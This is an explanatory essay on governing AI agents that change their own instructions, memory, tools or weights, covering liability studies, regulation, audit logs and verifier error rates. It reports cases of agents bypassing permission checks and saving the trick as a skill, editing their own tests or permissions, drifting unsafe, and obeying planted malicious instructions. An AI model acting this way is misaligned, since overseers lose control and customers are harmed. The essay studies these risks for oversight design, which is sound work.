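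Blame also depends on who carries out the harmful act. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human or an AI told the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. People might therefore blame an actuating system more than an advisory-only one for the same mistake, because no person makes or approves the actuating system's edit.

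### The risk of overruling the machine

A maintainer can also get into trouble for rejecting a proposal that turns out to be right. The best evidence for this comes from hypothetical malpractice cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The patient is harmed in every version. The researchers recruited a representative sample of US adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

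A doctor who rejected the larger dose gave the standard one, and vice versa. The results are easiest to compare by the treatment the patient received. The right-hand columns come from a repeat with 1,202 US adults, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

| Treatment given | First study: AI had recommended it | First study: AI had advised the other dose | Repeat: AI had recommended it | Repeat: AI had advised the other dose |
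|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In the first study, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.2 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.7, so participants gave more weight to the AI's advice than to ordinary medical practice. In the repeat study, the two effects were 0.4 and 0.3. People may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, but the researchers also changed the wording of the question, so the drop is hard to interpret.

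Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor who accepted standard advice higher than one who rejected it (6.0 versus 5.3).

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI is more likely to be held liable if the AI turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In every version of one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

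When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half the participants sided with the patient. Telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced that share to a third. An airline that measures its verifier's error rates might therefore protect its maintainer as well as its customers.

These results make approving a change safer for the maintainer than rejecting it. If she approves a bad sentence, she can point to the system's recommendation, but if she rejects a good one and the agent keeps cancelling bookings unasked, the log contains a correct warning that she overruled. This gives her a personal reason to agree with the system even when she doubts it, while an advisory-only design needs her to act on her doubts. However, nobody has run these experiments on software maintainers, and a manager who knows the maintainer may judge her more fairly than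 a stranger reading a vignette would.

Having the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result seems to reduce the penalty. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, again using a bleed that the AI had found and the radiologist missed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it before seeing the result and again afterward, 74 of 140 (53%) did. Participants may have given credit for the independent opinion or for looking twice.

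This gives the maintainer a second reason, besides any help in spotting errors, to write down what she would change before she opens the system's draft, though doing so takes time. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes one of the researchers, Grayson Baird, on the alternative, in which radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI and patients undergo unnecessary scans and tests.

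### The nearest human

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She calls this operator a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, whose instruments indicated that there was too much water, shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the blockage that set off the accident. Newspapers still reported it mainly as human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things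 worse, but she objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

An advisory-only design could put the maintainer in the same position. If the platform sends her 40 proposals a day, each with a two-line summary, she will eventually approve a bad one. The record will show that she approved it, but may not show who decided that 40 a day was reasonable.

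The crash studies support Elish's view that people judge a machine more gently when a human shares the controls. But the effect was small in the representative sample, and people readily blamed a machine that erred alone. The malpractice experiments are a poorer test of her argument than they may seem, because the doctor in them was free to choose. Jurors who blame him may be too harsh, but he did have control over the decision. Her argument depends on how much control the human has, which none of these experiments varied.

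In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) did vary how much choice people had, though they asked participants to judge their own responsibility. The 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten difficult situations. In each one, an AI left them six, four, two or only one of six possible actions, and they could also refuse them all. In the last situation, every option led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. So a reviewer with no real choice may feel little responsibility for the result, though outsiders will still blame her if Elish is right.

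A jury in a lawsuit can't assign any fault to an AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested who receives the share that jurors would otherwise give it. The researchers gave 199 mock jurors invented cases, including one in which an AI deleted business data without checking, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

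Three jurors initially divided responsibility for a leaked manuscript the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved all of the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another spread it among the other parties in proportion to their shares, which left the victim with 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

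Among the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some fault to the victim or the user in this way. Much of that was proportional spreading, as with the second juror. After allowing for it, the victim or the user still gained fault in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This broadens Elish's argument, since someone other than an operator can absorb the machine's blame. The airline's customer is both user and victim, and some jurors might decide she should have noticed the missing cancellation email.

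### Who owes the customer her fare

The airline is almost certainly responsible for the fare itself, whoever or whatever approved the sentence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That decision doesn't bind other courts, but it would be surprising if a company could escape its obligations to a customer by letting software edit itself.

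Human approval matters more in a negligence claim, where the victim has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If the maintainer approved the edit, the victim can challenge her review, and the airline, as her employer, will normally be liable for her negligence. If the system made the edit itself, the victim can instead challenge the decision to let it act, for example because nobody had measured the verifier's error rates. An actuating design therefore moves the dispute over human fault from one employee's review to the people who designed and approved the process.

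Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways for US courts to assign the AI's share of fault to the company that deployed it. A court could treat the AI like an employee, whose whole share counts as the employer's, or like a product, whose maker can be liable even without negligence, which is called strict liability. No US state has enacted strict liability specifically for AI products. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed, but only in discrimination cases. Otherwise, how the airline and its platform divide the cost will depend largely on their contract.

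The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A maintainer's careful review of a change would therefore not be a defence by itself.

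The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the customer recover her fare. Suppose instead that a self-change makes the agent drop passengers' notes about food allergies, and one of them falls ill on board. A court deciding whether the agent was defective has to consider the agent's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the agent was safe when it was sold if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control.

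That puts most of the risk of automatic self-changes on the platform that supplies the agent. The platform probably also remains liable if its system drafts the sentence and the airline's maintainer only approves it, since the platform supplied the change. But if the airline substantially rewrites the agent outside the platform's control, the airline can become liable as a manufacturer. An agent first sold in 2025 falls under the old law, but a substantial modification after the deadline, including one that results from continuous learning, can bring it under the new law.

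### Approving changes before anyone has drafted them

Some regulators approve a limited set of future changes in advance, a middle course between approving every change individually and leaving the choice to the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed version, for medical devices.

A hospital agent that advises doctors on drug doses might propose adding a sentence to its own instructions: "Check kidney function before recommending a dose." Whether the FDA can regulate that edit depends first on whether the agent counts as a medical device.

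Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from device regulation only if it meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In its latest guidance, from January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation but kept this condition. The condition applies to the advice the software gives, not to edits to the software. An exempt agent could therefore add the sentence with or without human approval, as long as it still met every condition afterward. If a change it made to itself led it to recommend doses without giving reasons, it could lose the exemption.

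The exemption's condition is met if a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, even if she never does. People often accept wrong recommendations, so the exemption is weak evidence that a human check protects patients.

If the agent is a medical device, its maker normally has to return to the FDA before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the FDA has authorized in advance. The plan describes the specific changes, the method for testing and installing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. In guidance last reissued in August 2025, the FDA also asks the maker to state whether it will implement each change automatically or manually. If the plan requires staff to review and install a change, the maker can't let the agent install it.

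Planning in advance suits changes within a fixed range, like those Google's Autopilot makes to memory limits. A plan might let the agent move the kidney-function threshold at which it warns a doctor, between stated limits and after a stated test. Permission to add any sentence the agent considers useful would almost certainly be too open-ended, because the maker couldn't describe or test the changes in advance.

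The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) don't require a new assessment. A substantial modification outside those limits does, whether a person or the system makes it. A company that substantially modifies a system it bought can also take on the provider's duties.

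The Act separately requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This duty to supervise the system's operation doesn't require a person to approve every self-change. The original Act applied these duties from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

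An agent that handles bookings is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the airline's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. Where a rule doesn't cover the airline's sentence, the table uses a comparable edit to a hospital or hiring system instead.

| Rule | If a person approves the edit | If the system makes the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's contract with its customer | The airline owes her the fare | The airline owes her the fare |
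| US negligence law | The victim can question the maintainer's review, for which the airline normally answers | The victim can question the decision to let the system act |
| FDA exemption for decision support (hospital) | The software stays exempt if it still meets every condition | The same |
| FDA change control plan (hospital) | No new submission if the plan covers the edit and manual installation | No new submission if the plan covers the edit and automatic installation |
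| EU AI Act (hiring) | New assessment for a substantial modification that the provider didn't plan for | The same |
| EU Product Liability Directive (injury to a passenger) | The platform probably stays liable for an edit it drafted; the airline may be liable for a substantial change of its own | The platform stays liable for changes within its control |

### What the record has to hold

Nobody can settle these questions fairly without a record of the change. Such a record is especially important under the Product Liability Directive, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply.

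Software teams keep detailed histories of their files, but these may leave out much of what matters. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a coding agent's record can be excellent until someone merges its work and still not show who had authority over the change or how to repair the damage. When an AI system recommends a change to itself, the record has to connect the original evidence to the customers the change affected.

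| What to record | For the confirmation sentence |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The conversations in which the agent cancelled without asking |
| Proposal | The exact words added or removed, and which version of which model drafted them |
| Verifier result | The verifier's version and settings, the cases it judged, its scores and the pass mark |
| Approver | The person or rule that let the change through, when, and what the person saw on the screen |
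| Old version | A complete copy of the previous instructions, ready to restore |
| Affected cases | Every conversation that the agent handled while the sentence was live |

The airline should record refusals too, since a rejected proposal may be the only sign that somebody knew about a fault. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which a supervising agent writes one log entry for every proposal it accepts or declines, with the reason for each refusal. Entries can't be removed later, and the worker agents that make the proposals can't write to the log. A company that has to delete customers' personal data on request would need to keep the conversations elsewhere and store only references to them in a permanent log.

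*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers protect logs so that any tampering is detectable, and that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. This reasoning is worth keeping as the system's account of the change, but it doesn't prove what caused the change. The exact edit and the test results are better evidence. Few industries have to keep such complete records. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), vehicle cybersecurity rules already require end-to-end traceability for software in cars, but there is no equivalent requirement for agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks.

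A complete log can show that the sentence was in the agent's instructions when the customer lost her fare, but not that it caused the loss. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the agent might have failed with the old instructions too. The airline can test this by replaying her request many times with each version. Suppose the agent fails in 2 of 20 runs with the old instructions and 12 of 20 with the new ones. The sentence then accounts for about ten of the twelve failures, so the chance that it caused hers is roughly five in six. That would meet the usual civil standard of more likely than not, though the estimate is rough with only 20 runs of each version. The airline can't run this test unless it has kept a copy of the old instructions.

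The approver's entry is the easiest to misread. A click shows that somebody with access to the maintainer's account pressed a button, but not that she read the sentence, understood what it would do or had time to check. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment clicked to approve a plainly dangerous command. A click also doesn't show that the maintainer had a real choice. Participants in Faas and colleagues' drone study could always refuse every option but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing couldn't save the drone. A maintainer can refuse a bad sentence and keep the old instructions, which is a real alternative unless her manager expects her to clear the queue by noon.

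The record can make her approval more informative by showing whether the screen displayed the exact edit or only the agent's summary of it, how many other proposals she handled that day, and what she wrote about the fault before she saw the draft. Those details would help her if she had reviewed the edit carefully and it failed anyway. They would also show when the airline had given her too little time or information to review it, in which case her name on the approval is little evidence of who was at fault.

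## Setting the default for each kind of self-change

An airline needs to choose in advance who handles each kind of self-change by default, and have a way to notice when a default is wrong. If someone had to decide this separately for each proposal, a hundred times a month, those decisions would become another approval queue.

### A procedure

1. Name the change: which part of the agent it alters, and what the agent could do afterwards that it couldn't do before.
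2. Ask whether the platform keeps the old version, and restore one as a test.
3. Estimate how much harm a bad version would do before somebody undid it.
4. Measure how often the verifier and the reviewer pass bad changes and turn away good ones.
5. Choose a rung of the ladder of designs.
6. Write down which results would move this kind of change up or down a rung.

It can be hard to tell which kind of change is being made. A note that loyalty-programme members needn't confirm cancellations is stored in the agent's memory but works as an instruction. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links agents' false memories of permission to unauthorized actions. The airline should therefore classify a change by its effect, not by where the platform stores it.

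The default should also keep self-changes separate from other changes. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed the instruction files of coding agents. Of these, 69% also changed other files, most often code, which divides the reviewer's attention.

Restoring the old text may not be enough to undo a change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback also has to restore the indexes and settings that depend on a memory or a piece of code.

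For the harm estimate, suppose the agent handles 1,000 cancellations a day, a bad sentence spoils 2% of them at a cost of $200 each, and nobody notices for three days. The harm before the change is undone is $12,000. If only 5% of conversations get the new sentence, the harm over three days is $600. But there would be only one failure a day instead of 20, so noticing the problem may take longer.

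*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when the consequences are hard to reverse. Self-changes with such consequences should have the same safeguards.

### What a proposal is worth

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares their expected value, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how common failures are. The same reasoning works for self-changes:

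value per proposal = (share good × share adopted × benefit) − (share bad × share let through × harm) − review cost.

The share adopted refers to the good proposals and the share let through to the bad ones. Rejecting everything without reading it scores zero.

In this example, an AI system proposes 100 changes to itself, 10 of them bad. Adopting a good change gains 1 point, adopting a bad one loses 10, and review loses none. A habitual approver adopts 97% of the good changes and catches 13.6% of the bad ones, the rates from Claude Code's permission prompts. The verifier has the error rates of Wang and Qi's AI judge, which passed 10% of bad work and failed 21% of good work. The careful reviewer adopts 60% of good changes and catches 80% of bad ones, which are assumed rates.

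| Check | Good changes adopted, of 90 | Bad changes let through, of 10 | Net value if harm is 10 | Net value if harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | −10 | −910 |
| Habitual approver | 87.3 | 8.6 | +1 | −777 |
| Careful reviewer | 54 | 2 | +34 | −146 |
| Verifier | 71.1 | 1 | +61 | −29 |
| Verifier, then habitual approver | 69.0 | 0.9 | +60 | −17 |
| Verifier, then careful reviewer | 42.7 | 0.2 | +41 | +23 |

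When the harm is 10, approval by a habitual approver is worth almost nothing, because nearly nine bad changes go live along with the good ones. The verifier alone does much better, with a total of 61. Adding the careful reviewer lowers the total to 41, because she rejects 28 more good changes and stops less than one more bad one.

When a change can't be reversed and a bad one does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, using the verifier alone is worse than rejecting everything, and only combining it with a careful reviewer is better. Adding her review improves the result once a bad change does about 36 times as much harm as a good one does good. She would have to read the 72 proposals that pass the verifier, so the gain of 23 disappears if the burden of reading each one exceeds about a third of the benefit of a good change.

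These rates come from different settings, and nobody has measured all of them on one queue of self-changes. The approver's figures are for single commands, and the verifier's are for single conversations. The careful reviewer catches more wrong recommendations than any group did in the earlier experiments, and she adopts more recommendations than clinicians did in most of the hospital trials. Wang and Qi acknowledge that the verifier's false-admit rate could be as high as 37%. At that rate, the verifier's value falls from 61 to 34 when the harm is 10, and the combination's value falls from +23 to −31 when the harm is 100.

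The share of bad proposals matters just as much. With a harm of 10, the habitual approver breaks even when 10% of proposals are bad and the verifier when 44% are. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one measurement from agents that update their own memories and skills while trading in a simulated market. Safeguards on accepting updates cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. If both figures are shares of all updates, the safeguards are worthwhile when a harmful update does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an improvement does good.

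The share of good proposals can be much lower than 90%. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for agents' tasks and improves itself in rounds. In each round, a model or the researchers proposed one edit. The system kept four of 32 edits. Many of the other 28 may have been useless rather than harmful, but the system still had to test each one.

### When both checks miss the same change

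The +23 also assumes that the verifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the reviewer's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checks fail together. If one misses a share *p* of bad changes, the other misses a share *q*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share missed by both = *pq* + ρ√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)].

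With *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.20, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), 2% of bad changes pass both checks. The combination's value falls to zero at a correlation of only 0.19. If the reviewer misses everything the verifier misses, 10% of bad changes pass and the value is about −57.

A correlation of 0.19 is not high. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on whether fixed statements were true, partly by reading the models' internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models with those correlations did the checking here, the value would be about −21 or −9, respectively. The correlation between a person and a verifier could be lower or higher, and would probably rise if the maintainer saw the verifier's verdict before making up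 her own mind.

The model that drafts a change can share faults with the model that judges it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

Choosing a judge from another developer may help little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. An airline choosing a judge should probably give accuracy priority over having a different developer.

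Results from experiments with planted errors differ on how much extra judges help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviewers matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a panel that blocks a change whenever any member objects would presumably reject many good changes.

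### Changes that last and build on each other

A bad self-change stays in the agent and can shape later changes, whereas a doctor who follows a bad alert makes one bad prescription. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check, saves the trick as a reusable skill and earns a high score for it. If a later model learns from that agent's work, it may pick up the trick too, and deleting the skill won't remove the trick from the new model.

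The formula treats harm as a single number, so an airline has to include everything a bad change does until somebody finds it. Even the verifier in the example lets through one bad change per 100 proposals. At 100 proposals a month, 12 bad changes would be live after a year if nobody removed any.

Agents can also drift even when no single change looks bad. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that stored memories only from harmless tasks. Attacks on them soon succeeded more often, and the agents never returned to their original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a system that kept adding validation steps after failures until its workflow became over-defensive and it did worse on simple tasks it had already mastered. An airline agent could end up the same way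 after ten sensible instructions like "confirm before any cancellation".

Success rates can hide such damage. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) let an agent in a simulated bank write itself a skill from past work. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 74.1% to 83.7%, with 23 tasks newly right and 10 newly wrong. In tests where the researchers planted malicious instructions in the bank's data, the share of runs with unauthorized changes to accounts also rose, from 58.3% to 68.5%.

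This probably happened because the skill's instructions had the agent look through more transactions and files before acting, which also exposed it to more of the planted text. Another learning method raised success to 85.9% while the rate of unauthorized changes stayed almost the same (59.5%), so better performance doesn't have to reduce security. But a verifier that counted only completed tasks couldn't have detected the difference in security between the two methods.

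In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the condition that a change should be adopted only if its gains on tasks the agent was failing outweigh its possible losses on tasks the agent was completing. Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks and a new sentence fixes a quarter of those failures, a gain of five points. The sentence must then break fewer than one in 16 of the tasks that used to succeed. Verification also takes more test tasks as the agent improves, because the remaining gains are smaller. As a rule of thumb, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many.

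In one respect, self-changes are easier to check than prescriptions or emergency braking. The airline can try a change before relying on it, much as Google tries out new Autopilot methods.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real trial of this kind. LinkedIn's system evolves the prompts of its support agent, usually in weekly cycles. It discards any prompt that breaks a fixed business rule, tests the rest on past cases and releases them in stages, with the previous version ready to restore. In a two-week randomized comparison with the old agent, self-service rates were 9.0 percentage points higher for questions and 4.8 points higher for cancellations. The share of requests sent to the right place was 30.6 points higher.

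The new system also searched help articles differently, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of self-change, and two weeks is too short to reveal slow drift. The trial does show that a company can measure such a system's effect on real customers before committing to it.

### A default for each kind

The table gives starting defaults for a business agent like the airline's. They are a judgement from the evidence so far, since nobody has compared them with other defaults in a trial.

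| Self-change | Starting default | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Act and report with undo | The platform keeps old entries, and the new entry records a fact rather than a rule or a permission |
| Instructions | Approval required; opt-out default once the airline has measured its verifier | Replay past conversations, then try the edit on a small share of new ones |
| Tool definitions and skills | Approval required; opt-out default for corrected descriptions once the airline has measured its verifier | Tests call the tool, and the agent gains no new access |
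| Surrounding code | Approval required | Tests pass, and staff can restore the old version without the agent's help |
| Weights | Approval required | The platform keeps the old weights and tests the agent's whole job; otherwise, no change |
| The system's own permissions, tests or verifier | Passive notice or interruptive alert; a person makes any change | The approver and the settings are out of the system's reach |

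An AI system gets the most freedom to change its memory because one wrong fact usually affects few conversations, and staff can read and delete it. Even so, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Google's Gemini CLI requires approval before it applies memories or skills it has extracted automatically, while Claude Code writes memories for a project and lets the user inspect and edit them. *Layered Mutability* (2026) warns that a reviewer can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will influence later decisions, which is a reason to report every entry.

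Instructions are the hardest case, and the evidence is mixed. Wang and Qi's platform may apply edits to instructions, tools and skills unattended once it has measured its verifier. Yang and colleagues argue that instruction files need human review, because no automatic test can tell whether an edit is true, necessary and up to date. Earlier reviews of changes to these files had raised 1,962 valid concerns, most of which the AI reviewers in the original requests had missed. When Yang and colleagues gave three AI coding agents the full repository and asked them to review the changes, the agents raised only 1.3–3.9% of those concerns.

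That figure is very low, but it doesn't mean AI would miss 96% of bad edits, since many concerns were about completeness or wording. The agents also judged the edits by reading them, whereas Wang and Qi's verifier checks what the airline agent does with them. Running the agent should reveal a sentence that makes it cancel the wrong booking, but may miss one that cites last year's baggage fee if no test conversation mentions baggage. A person should therefore keep approving edits that state facts or policy, even after the airline has a good verifier for behaviour.

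The confirmation sentence should start with an approval-required default, because the airline doesn't yet have enough evidence about its judge. With a larger set of labelled tasks and a low measured false-admit rate, the airline could move similar sentences to an opt-out default.

Wang and Qi's platform can restore a model's previous weights, but it still requires a person to sign off on new ones because the AI judge that checks them can fail silently. A reviewer can't evaluate weights by reading them, so in practice she approves the test results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and recommends treating weight changes as out of scope for production systems.

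The last row is the strictest because an edit to the verifier affects every later proposal. If an edit doubled the false-admit rate from 10% to 20%, every 100 later proposals would be worth 51 instead of 61 when the harm is 10, and −129 instead of −29 when the harm is 100. Gong and colleagues recommend letting an agent propose new skills but not letting it alter its security tests or widen its own permissions, and leaving approval of a new evaluator to an authority the change can't modify. The table's default is slightly stricter because a person writes the edit as well as approving it.

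A table like this is a standing policy. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules blocked less overreach than people who decided case by case, so the airline should test its defaults on known bad changes before relying on them.

### The case for keeping every self-change advisory

Most self-changes, unlike emergency braking, can wait a few days, so waiting for a person's approval does little harm. That person may also know things that no log of past conversations contains, such as an upcoming change to the airline's refund policy. No published verifier for self-changes has error rates known precisely enough to justify relying on it alone to catch a harmful change.

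This argument is stronger if small errors accumulate over hundreds of changes, because a person who understands the whole set of instructions may be the only one to notice that they have become contradictory or excessive. Having to approve each change also gives her a reason to keep reading the instructions.

All of this depends on her reading them. In Yang and colleagues' sample, 71.9% of the requests to change instruction files got no substantive review from a human or an AI. The true figure may be higher, because they included only requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. When the harm is 10, the formula gives +1 for a habitual approver and +61 for the verifier, so a nominally advisory-only design can be much worse than an actuating one with a measured check. Keeping everything advisory is reasonable for an airline whose agent makes five proposals a month,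 but with 500 it would need far more reviewers or far fewer proposals.

### The case for wider automation

If a system asks for permission too often, people stop it from asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For those users, the alternative to an automated check is often no check, which is the worst row in the table of values.

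An automated check can also improve quickly. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The experiments on training reviewers provide no evidence that people improve as fast.

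However, auto mode judges single actions rather than lasting changes. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

The evidence so far supports automating changes that are easy to undo, and doing so early, before reviewers form the habit of approving everything, but it doesn't support automating irreversible changes. Some designs combine approval with an automatic undo. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, a system that rewrites an agent's source code but needs the user's approval to deploy the result, and can roll back if the updated agent fails its health checks.

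### Signs that a default is wrong

| What to measure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bad proposals | The reviewer or verifier catches fewer than the airline assumed | Recalculate the values and move down a rung |
| Approvals | Nearly everything passes, including planted proposals | Rotate reviewers and send each one fewer proposals |
| Comments | Reviewers write less as they approve more | Have a second person check a sample of approvals |
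| Queue | Proposals wait longer each month | Stop low-value proposals before they reach a person |
| Reversals | Staff undo more changes than the verifier's error rate predicts | Return that kind of change to approval required |
| Tasks an early version passed | The current agent fails more of them | Restore the early version and add changes back one at a time |

A reviewer who approves nearly every proposal may be judging them well or not reading them at all. In the worked example, 71 of the 72 proposals that pass the verifier are good, so a perfect reviewer would approve almost 99% of them. Only planting bad proposals can show whether a reviewer is reading. The planted proposals should be ones the verifier would pass, since the reviewer is there to catch those. Some should delete text rather than add it, because all seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions.

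Changes in a reviewer's approval rate over time are more informative than the rate at a single point. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient across the board. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like habit.

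The typical wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rate alongside the defects found later. Hurrying the reviewer is the worst response to a growing queue. The airline could instead raise the minimum expected benefit required for a proposal to reach a reviewer.

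The verifier also needs monitoring. Gorbett and colleagues' work suggests a check that requires no labelled answers. The airline asks the verifier whether the new version is better than the old one, then separately asks whether the old one is better than the new. If the verifier answers yes both times, it must be wrong at least once. A verifier that consistently picks the worse version will pass this test, so the airline still needs planted proposals.

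A chosen change may also do worse in use than in testing, because the version with the best score was often lucky. In one of Wang and Qi's experiments, the chosen version scored 20 percentage points lower on new tasks than on the tasks used to choose it, though the gap could have been chance. They recommend reserving some test tasks that the verifier never uses to choose a version.

Thresholds are easier to respect if the airline sets them before it favours a particular change. If only one adopted change in 72 is bad, as in the worked example, the chance of three or more bad ones among the next 20 is about one in 400. If the airline has to undo three of 20 adopted changes because they did harm, it should therefore stop making changes of that kind automatically and measure its verifier again.
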